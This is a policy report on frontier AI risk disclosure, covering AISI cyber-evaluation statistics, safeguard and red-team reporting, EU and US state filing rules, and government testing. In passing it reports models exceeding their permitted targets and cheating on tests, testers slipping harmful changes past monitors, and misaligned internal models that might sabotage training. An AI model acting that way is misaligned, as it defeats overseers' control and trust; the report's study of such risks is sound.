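The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version, which AISI tested a month later, succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled.

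With so few runs, luck could explain much of the difference. A *confidence interval* shows how much. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a small number of runs that each succeed or fail, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

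Here $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, this becomes

$$\frac{0.492 \pm 0.343}{1.384},$$

or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%. They overlap for roughly half their length.

Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a probability of about 0.37 that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the versions were equally able. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 30% to 60%.

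Other evidence suggests that the newer version was better. It completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never completed it. The number of steps completed is also more informative than success or failure, because it distinguishes a run that stopped at step 31 from one that stopped at step 2. In its first round of tests, AISI reported an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

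Results of zero need the most care, because developers use them to argue that a model is safe. The textbook 95% interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has zero width when no run succeeds, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in $n$ runs goes up to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which, with $z = 1.96$, is 28% for 10 runs and 3.7% for 100. A system card should therefore report "0 of 10", never just "0%".

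In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89% (the Wilson formula gives the same result). A second model that scores 87 might therefore be no better. ISED's interval describes how the model would do on other, similar questions. AISI ran a single task, The Last Ones, ten times, so its interval describes further attempts on the same simulated network, not how often the model would succeed against a different company.

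AISI addressed that limitation by explaining that its simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also disclosed that each run had a budget of 100 million *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write), and that performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with more money might therefore succeed more often than 3 times in 10, and possibly more often than the interval's upper bound.

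### What to report about safeguards

A test of dangerous capabilities can measure what the model can do, or what users can get it to do with safeguards on, and the results can be very different. If a filter blocks most of the answers and the report doesn't mention the filter, the model will look less capable than it is, and a regulator may underestimate the danger if someone breaks the filter. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with and without safeguards, and reporting how many questions the model refused to answer.

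A model's score without safeguards may be lower than its maximum. McCaslin and colleagues found that in two tests in an earlier OpenAI model card, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, possibly because the training that removed the refusals also damaged the model. For this reason, it is good that METR tested both the final version of Sol and one it calls "railfree".

Comparisons between models should hold safeguards constant. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. Its announcement of Astra reports that Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", against 0% for Astra. It is unclear from that sentence whether Astra's safeguards were off too. If they were on, they could account for part of the improvement.

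The report should then describe how hard testers tried to break the safeguards. If testers could not bypass a filter, that is stronger evidence after two months of trying than after an afternoon. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a team spends 240 person-hours over six weeks and develops 47 ways to get past the model's refusals and 39 ways around its content filters. The developer should report totals like these, the testers' skill, whether they knew how the safeguards worked, and the success rate of the best attack as well as the average. Real attackers share their best methods, so an average that includes dozens of useless ones understates the risk.

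The developer should also list the gaps it knows about in its safeguards and the possible gaps it did not test. A filter that looks for biology questions in English text may miss the same questions in a photograph or another language. Some safeguards are weaker than their names suggest. *Unlearning*, for instance, is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but a determined user may be able to recover it.

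The report should state whether the tested configuration is the one people will use. Developers often test a near-final version and then keep training it. They may also switch off a filter for certain business customers or their own staff. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who tested only an earlier version to estimate how much more capable the released one is.

To return to the invented filter, 60 of 500 harmful prompts got through at first, and 10 of 500 after retraining. The Wilson intervals are about 9% to 15% and 1% to 4%, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. But the engineers had seen the 500 prompts before they retrained the filter, and it may have learned to recognise these particular prompts. A good report would say something like this:

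> The filter was on during both tests, in the version all customers receive. We first tested it with 500 English prompts, and 60 (12%) got a useful answer. After retraining, 10 of the same 500 (2%) did. Of 500 new prompts, written by people who had not seen the first set, 25 (5%) did. Three specialists then spent 80 hours trying to bypass the filter and found one method that worked in 9 of 20 attempts. We have not tested images or languages other than English.

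This is six sentences long and contains nothing useful to an attacker. It is also much less flattering than the equally true statement "we reduced failures from 12% to 2%".

### What three developers' reports left out

Three of STREAM's authors applied the checklist to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. These were among the most detailed reports available, and all came out before STREAM, so their writers could not have followed it.

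| | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report released | 16 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
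| Example of a gap | A test format that hid progress over o1 | No sample question from a private 33-question weapons test | No human experts to compare with on any biology or chemistry benchmark |

Google DeepMind's omission was the most serious for a reader trying to judge the danger. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become worrying. The analysts added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The human scores for the virology test came from a harder version than the one given to Gemini, so that comparison favours the model.

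The analysts found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report. Each company did something that another did not, so developers could improve a lot by copying each other. No report even partly met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The analysts could only suggest reasons for the omissions. Companies may worry about helping attackers, revealing trade secrets, or letting test questions leak into the training data of later models. These concerns might justify withholding some prompts, but a developer can usually publish one sample question with the pathogen's name removed. The same concerns do not explain missing intervals or human scores, which would not help an attacker. Inattention and tight release schedules seem more likely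 reasons for leaving those out.

The comparison covers only three reports and one type of danger, the grades required judgement, and the analysts' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. But a much larger survey from June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), also found basic details missing. It collected about 100,000 published results and checked them for the few settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The survey draws on databases and leaderboards, so it may have missed settings that a developer published only in a PDF.

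Readers can rarely make up for this by checking another source, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether such a difference comes from the test conditions or from a mistake.

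When the analysts chose their reports in 2025, some developers had published less than any of the three in the table: either nothing for their flagship models, or too little about biology and chemistry to compare. People are already using a model by the time a late report appears, though a tight schedule may explain the delay. A developer that has not finished its report by release day can still publish the completed results, a list of unfinished tests, the reason for the delay and a date for the rest. If it released the model before finishing a test of dangerous abilities, it should say so on the first page.

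## Filing the reports that regulators require

A developer that publishes its risk findings weeks after release may now be breaking a law or a signed commitment. California requires the largest developers to publish a summary of catastrophic risks by the day a model comes out, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice must give the AI Office a much longer report, in confidence, by the day the model goes on the market.

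### What goes into the EU Model Report

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing reduces developers' administrative burden and gives them more legal certainty. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the Model Report. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

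The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for dangers that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. The term covers harm to public health, security and fundamental rights, a much broader range than the mass-casualty events that the American state laws deal with.

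A Model Report starts by describing the model's architecture, training method, training data, capabilities and tendencies, and the tools and access it has. The developer lists every version on the market or in use and explains how their risks and safeguards differ. This would have helped in the argument over Mythos Preview's hacking ability, where people had different versions in mind. The developer also supplies the rules the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user types anything).

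The developer must then justify proceeding by explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable. It must state its safety margin, how it decided, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For the invented biology filter, the developer might write that its case fails if someone publishes a method that gets through in more than 10% of attempts. These conditions are among the most useful items in the report because the developer should update it if one of them comes true. But developers may be tempted to leave them vague, and a condition such as "if the threat environment changes significantly" would almost never force an update.

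The developer then reports all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each test, it gives much the same details as in a public report that follows STREAM, and compares the scores across model versions. The important difference is that a developer can choose which tests to put in a system card, but must give the regulator all the relevant results, although it still decides which ones are relevant.

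For each relevant evaluation, the developer gives the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Random selection is meant to stop the developer from showing only its favourite answers. But five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If 10% of outputs contain some bad behaviour, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. If 1% do, the chance is about 5%, and the AI Office would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to add any *trajectory* (the record of a model's steps through a task) that matters for understanding a risk, and to supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks. Officials should ask for a larger sample when they read that a model cheats on tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

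The section on safeguards covers every safety measure and its limits. As an example of a limit, the Code says that training a model on samples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The developer also describes its security measures and the attackers they should keep out, which must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

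If outsiders tested the model or reviewed its security, the developer attaches their reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose the testers. The outsiders keep control over publishing their findings. If no outsider tested the model, the developer must show that the Code permitted this.

Finally, the developer describes in general terms how it will develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. It must also report developments that change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. In its safety framework, which the AI Office also sees, the developer must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached so far. These forecasts partly close the "foresight gap" that worried Mulani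 and Whittlestone. They do not bind the developer, because the Code treats information about future plans as subject to change.

### When the Model Report is due

| Event | What the developer does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It approves its safety framework, or an update | Gives the AI Office the unredacted text | 5 business days |
| It places a new model on the market | Gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of market placement |
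| The report is not ready, and the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith | Files an interim report without delay, then the full one | Up to 15 business days late |
| It changes a model in a way that undermines its case for acceptable risk | Reassesses the risk and updates the report | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines that case, such as a near-miss | Updates the report | Within a "reasonable" time |
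| It approves an update to the report | Gives the AI Office the new version | 5 business days |
| The model remains among its most capable on the market | Files an updated report | At least every six months |

A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

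The five-day limits are less strict than they look because they run from the developer's own internal approval. A company with a slow approval process could learn of a problem in March, finish its update in May and still meet the limit, though it would have to argue that the two-month delay was reasonable.

These deadlines also leave the AI Office no guaranteed time to read a report before people start using the model. A developer could file the report and launch the model on the same day. An interim report has to include only the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the wider risk, so the AI Office could receive the developer's conclusion three weeks before the test results, with the model already on sale. The Model Report is therefore mainly a tool for supervising models already on the market, and a government that wants to influence a release needs earlier contact with the developer.

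### The filing and the public summary

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where a national security law requires them. The report therefore includes trade secrets, which the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

The public gets much less than the regulator. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but a summary must still include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory can keep the random samples, the conditions for failure and the six-month plans private. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model.

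Someone who has only the summary can't tell whether the full report supports it. The AI Office has both and could compare them with little effort. It can also ask for documents that the Model Report does not contain, such as a detailed description of the architecture, which the developer has to keep for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market.

### California's SB 53

California instead trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies can verify the companies' claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the filings.

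AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a *frontier developer* as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The law concerns only *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control.

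Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. It covers ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage risks from their own internal use of models. They must review it at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

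When releasing a model, every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with seven facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card containing all this is enough. The developer may redact either document on the grounds described earlier, such as trade secrets and public safety.

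SB 53 requires the risk summaries only from large frontier developers, although the explainer in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* suggests that every frontier developer must include them. The explainer correctly describes how the bill was narrowed. The final version doesn't require safety protocols before training begins, as SB 1047 would have done had Governor Newsom not vetoed it in 2024, and it doesn't require developers to disclose how they test their models. A developer could therefore comply with a few careful paragraphs that would meet almost none of the criteria in STREAM.

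Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These are the only regular risk filings under SB 53 that are not tied to a model's release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced most of the original text with language close to that of California's law. Guides from 2025 can mislead developers because they describe the original version, which covered companies spending over $100 million on computing and banned them from deploying models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

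Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one core template, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits.

The New York column below follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois details marked "May text" come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which was filed ten days before the bill passed. A developer should check these details against the final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

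| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Same | Same |
| Companies with the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it handles the same ten | Same ten topics, in California's wording (May text) |
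| Report at release | Basic facts; risk summaries from large developers | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries (May text) |
| Who gets the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| How often | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to (May text) |
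| Ownership statement | None | Every two years, or sooner after a material change | Every year, or sooner after a material change (May text) |

Law firms have disagreed about when Illinois developers must start publishing reports at release. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists only the framework and the audits among the requirements that start in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, also includes transparency reporting. It is safer to assume January 2027, and doing so adds little work because California and New York will both require such a report by then.

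New York, unlike California, requires an ownership statement. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, and name three contacts for government questions. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

The states also differ in how they handle the internal-use summaries. All three treat them as confidential, and New York and California exempt them from public records requests. But New York's office may pass them to other government bodies and has discretion over how much weight to give trade secrets. California's rule on forwarding documents covers incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention the summaries. A developer that sends the same text to both states should write it for New York's wider group of possible readers.

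### Whether federal law will override the states

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding these state duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts so far. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override some conflicting state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

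Federal pressure can still affect state legislation without a federal statute. Utah's House considered a Republican's bill that resembled SB 53 and used the same $10^{26}$ threshold. The White House told a Senate leader in February that the bill was "unfixable", and it later died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The most relevant proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan pair of House members introduced in July 2026. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of all three state laws, but the phrase leaves unclear whether a duty already in force would count as new. On 19 November, one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would turn the section into a floor, so that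 state laws more protective than the federal one would still apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that she had not released the full text.

Senate negotiators had a more ambitious draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. But the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress.

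A developer should therefore prepare for New York's and Illinois's January deadlines. Even if Congress then passes a federal minimum standard that preserves "more protective" state laws, someone will have to decide which laws qualify, and the developer would probably have to keep filing in the meantime.

### Models that a company uses before release

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Developers increasingly use their best models internally to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. A *misaligned* model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's software, or corrupt its successor's training data. A thief or a dishonest employee could also use the model against others.

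Most filing duties start too late to reveal how a developer uses a model internally before release. SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The EU Model Report is due when the model goes on the market. It has to describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, but that work may have happened months earlier. The EU Code requires lighter tests during development, but it sets no date for a Model Report on a model that the company never puts on the market.

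The states' quarterly summaries fill part of the gap. A large developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under a literal reading, a company that makes no assessment has nothing to send. The company's framework must describe how it assesses this risk, and the company must follow its framework, which narrows the loophole. But the company writes the framework, so it has a lot of control over how often it makes an assessment. The law does not explain what a summary should contain.

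*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, an April 2026 proposal by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues at MATS Research, tries to fill in the missing contents of these reports. It covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research or maintaining the systems that train models, even if the public can use the same model. It would therefore include a public chatbot that also edits the company's training code, which a definition limited to secret models would miss.

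| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; any jump in a dangerous ability; internal models' share of the computing used to run models inside the company |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
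| Safeguards | Monitoring, logs and human approval; whether testers tried to make the model fool its monitors; results of tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond |

The computing figure would be useful to governments because a company that moves most of this computing to internal models may be automating its own research. But publishing the exact figure could intensify the race described earlier, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough or scaled figure, or giving the exact one only to regulators and to outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

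They also warn that descriptions of safeguards could help attackers get around them, and that information reaching a misaligned model could help it do the same. Research-skill tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may be near the top score. They therefore propose reporting scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A company could also tell regulators immediately that an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, and publish this after a short delay.

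Embarrassment is harder to solve. A company that lets a model work for days with little supervision may worry about the reaction, and a vague public summary won't stop a regulator from being alarmed by the full version. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but argue that it is in the company's own interest to find worrying uses, because it can fix them before they cause an incident. That is a good reason for a company to look for problems but a weaker reason to tell a regulator about them, since the company could fix them quietly.

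A better argument is that outsiders find things the staff missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is only one case, and the company invited the scrutiny, but three weeks of one person's time is not much to ask of a developer that uses its models to work on its own training code.

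Here is how an invented company might answer the main questions in a quarterly summary:

> From July to September, our most capable internal model, a stronger version of the one we sell, wrote code and generated training data. It usually worked for up to four hours without human steering. Experts reviewed 70% of its changes to our training systems, and automated monitors checked the rest. Our testers tried 50 times to get a harmful change past the monitors and succeeded 6 times. We now require human review of every change to the monitors. About 400 employees have access to the model. We consider the risk of serious sabotage low, and would reconsider if the model began working for more than a day at a time.

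The summary becomes more useful when officials can compare it with the next one. If the four hours become two days and the 70% falls to 30%, they have a reason to call the company, even if it still considers the risk low.

### Burden, duplication and vagueness

The best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist estimated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 passed in 2025. Very few of those dealt with frontier models, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of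 filing under SB 53.

In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, argues more specifically that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. The revenue threshold largely addresses this concern for frontier disclosure, because a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million publishes seven simple facts at release and needs no framework or quarterly summary.

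The Model Report is a burden even for a large company, because the people who understand the test results have to write much of it, and they are busiest just before release. The 15-day extension helps, and a team that records its methods while it runs each test will have less to write at the end. If a developer still can't explain by release day how it tested the model for dangerous abilities, the problem is probably with the testing itself.

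Duplication is a fairer complaint. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the state laws an "emerging patchwork". On the default schedule, a large developer will send 12 internal-use summaries a year to three state agencies. The usual reply, which is mostly right, is that the laws are nearly identical, so one text can serve all three. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California, and one system card can serve as the release report in every state. Schruers's own example of conflicting rules is that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. The frontier laws contain no conflict like that.

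The EU filing differs enough from the state reports to need its own document, but a developer can save work by writing it first, because it contains most of what the states want summarized, while the state reports contain only a small part of what the AI Office wants. To produce the state reports, the developer then has to pick out the risks that meet the states' definition of catastrophe and remove what the public should not see.

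One good federal report would still be better than three copies of a state report. Even Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objects to stopping the states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, companies would lose little by filing federally, and the states would have less reason to ask for their own copies. California and New York already let their agencies accept an equivalent federal rule for incident reports, but not for frameworks or release reports.

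The objection about vagueness is the most serious. SB 53 does not explain how detailed an "approach" or a "summary" should be, and *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the questions that California still has to settle. The report defends flexible rules by arguing that AI changes so fast that governments may lock in bad policy if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Letting companies choose their methods and disclose the evidence gives lawmakers something to learn from. This argument is persuasive for the choice of test methods, because a list of required benchmarks from 2025 would already be out of date.

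The same flexibility gives companies a reason to promise little, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. A promise of "appropriate oversight" is probably too vague for a company to be caught breaking it, unlike a promise that a person will review every change to its training code. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should help, and the state's office may write rules and consider further reporting duties. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power over what a framework contains, so a stricter standard there would probably need a new law. In the meantime, officials in either state can test each sentence in a framework by asking what the company would have to do to break it.

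## Briefing governments and giving their testers early access

A written filing gives officials only what the developer chose to include. Developers also brief some governments in private, let those governments' testers use models before release, supply versions with weaker safeguards, and make engineers available to answer questions. In the United States and Britain, this is almost entirely voluntary.

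### What officials can learn from access

A briefing is fast because a company can call an agency on the day its testers find something, before anyone has worked out how serious it is. Officials can also ask about whatever the company left out. In a meeting, people will admit to doubts that their lawyers would remove from a filing. But a conversation leaves a poor record, so the agency should write down what it heard and ask the company to correct any errors.

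Officials with access to the model itself can run tests that the developer didn't think of or couldn't run. For example, a government weapons scientist may know facts about pathogens that she cannot legally tell a company, so she can't ask the company to test for them. If the model runs on a classified government system, she can ask it about them herself.

Versions with reduced safeguards let officials measure for themselves what the model can do without its filter. They need to know this because anyone who stole the model would probably not run the filter.

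The developer's engineers know how to make the model perform well. Without their help, a government tester could choose the wrong harness and badly underestimate a dangerous ability. Engineers can also explain an odd result in minutes. But they may explain away a real problem, so testers should try to confirm any explanation with their own tests before accepting it.

### The American testing agreements

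The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the industry's main point of contact for government testing. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

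The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says CAISI can test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. Developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

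CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that the public had never seen. This count shows that the arrangement is more than a formality, but NIST did not break it down by company, model or depth, so a month-long investigation and a quick rerun of a benchmark may each count as one. NIST also describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary and mentions no power to delay a release.

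### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure for what happens after someone finds a dangerous ability, which an agreement with one testing body doesn't settle. The paper uses *dual-use capabilities* to mean abilities that seriously threaten security or public safety, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Many of these abilities also have defensive uses.

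They based the procedure on coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Their version has three roles:

1. A *finder*, such as the developer or an independent researcher, collects evidence of the capability and reports it.
2. A *coordinator* inside the US government receives all such reports and passes on the ones that matter.
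3. *Defenders*, mainly government agencies but also AI companies, computing providers and other businesses, analyse the threat and respond before the capability becomes public.

A developer might discover on 1 March that a model it plans to release on 1 June can break into a common type of hospital software. Reporting this at once would give hospitals three months to repair the software before the release, whereas they would have no time if they first learned of it from the system card. Defenders may also be able to use the model to look for the flaws themselves. One of the proposal's worked examples is a cyberattack capability that the government and developers use to protect critical infrastructure.

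When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, Executive Order 14110 still required developers to report test results. Even so, they thought that finders had reasons to keep quiet, that the government was badly organised to use what it received, and that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by models. They wanted Congress to name the coordinator and strengthen the reporting duties, and Congress or the president to choose a lead agency for each group of defenders. They also wanted developers to prepare response plans in advance and set up a way for outside researchers to report capabilities.

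Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal complained that nobody had precisely defined a dangerous capability. A vague definition can lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability and others to stay silent for fear that a report falls outside the legal protections. The proposal doesn't solve this problem, and it assumes that tests for dangerous capabilities exist and will improve. A central office could also delay urgent warnings, although the proposal also lets companies contact defenders directly.

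### The Mythos Preview briefings

Anthropic's Mythos Preview closely resembled the cyber example that O'Brien and colleagues had invented two years earlier. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. According to longform.social, a little-known website, Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others on the model's risks and benefits. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides called the meeting "productive".

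| Step in the proposal | What happened in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| The finder reports the capability privately | Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and others |
| One coordinator collects and sorts the reports | No federal office had this job for AI capabilities |
| A lead agency takes charge of the response | Officials were still debating which bodies should oversee such models in May |
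| Defenders get time before the capability spreads | Selected partners received the model while the public did not |

Practice therefore matched the first and last parts of the proposal, which a company could carry out alone, but not the middle part. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the White House had been "scrambling" since the announcement to understand what Mythos could do. The briefings had evidently not prepared the people who would have to decide on a response.

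Limiting the release probably helped defenders more than the briefings did. But Anthropic chose the partners, and organisations it did not choose could not use the model to test their own systems. Defenders' head start also depended on other developers, because it would end once any developer released such a model widely or an attacker obtained one. OpenAI had a comparable model and was giving it to a small set of companies through its own programme.

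### The June 2026 order

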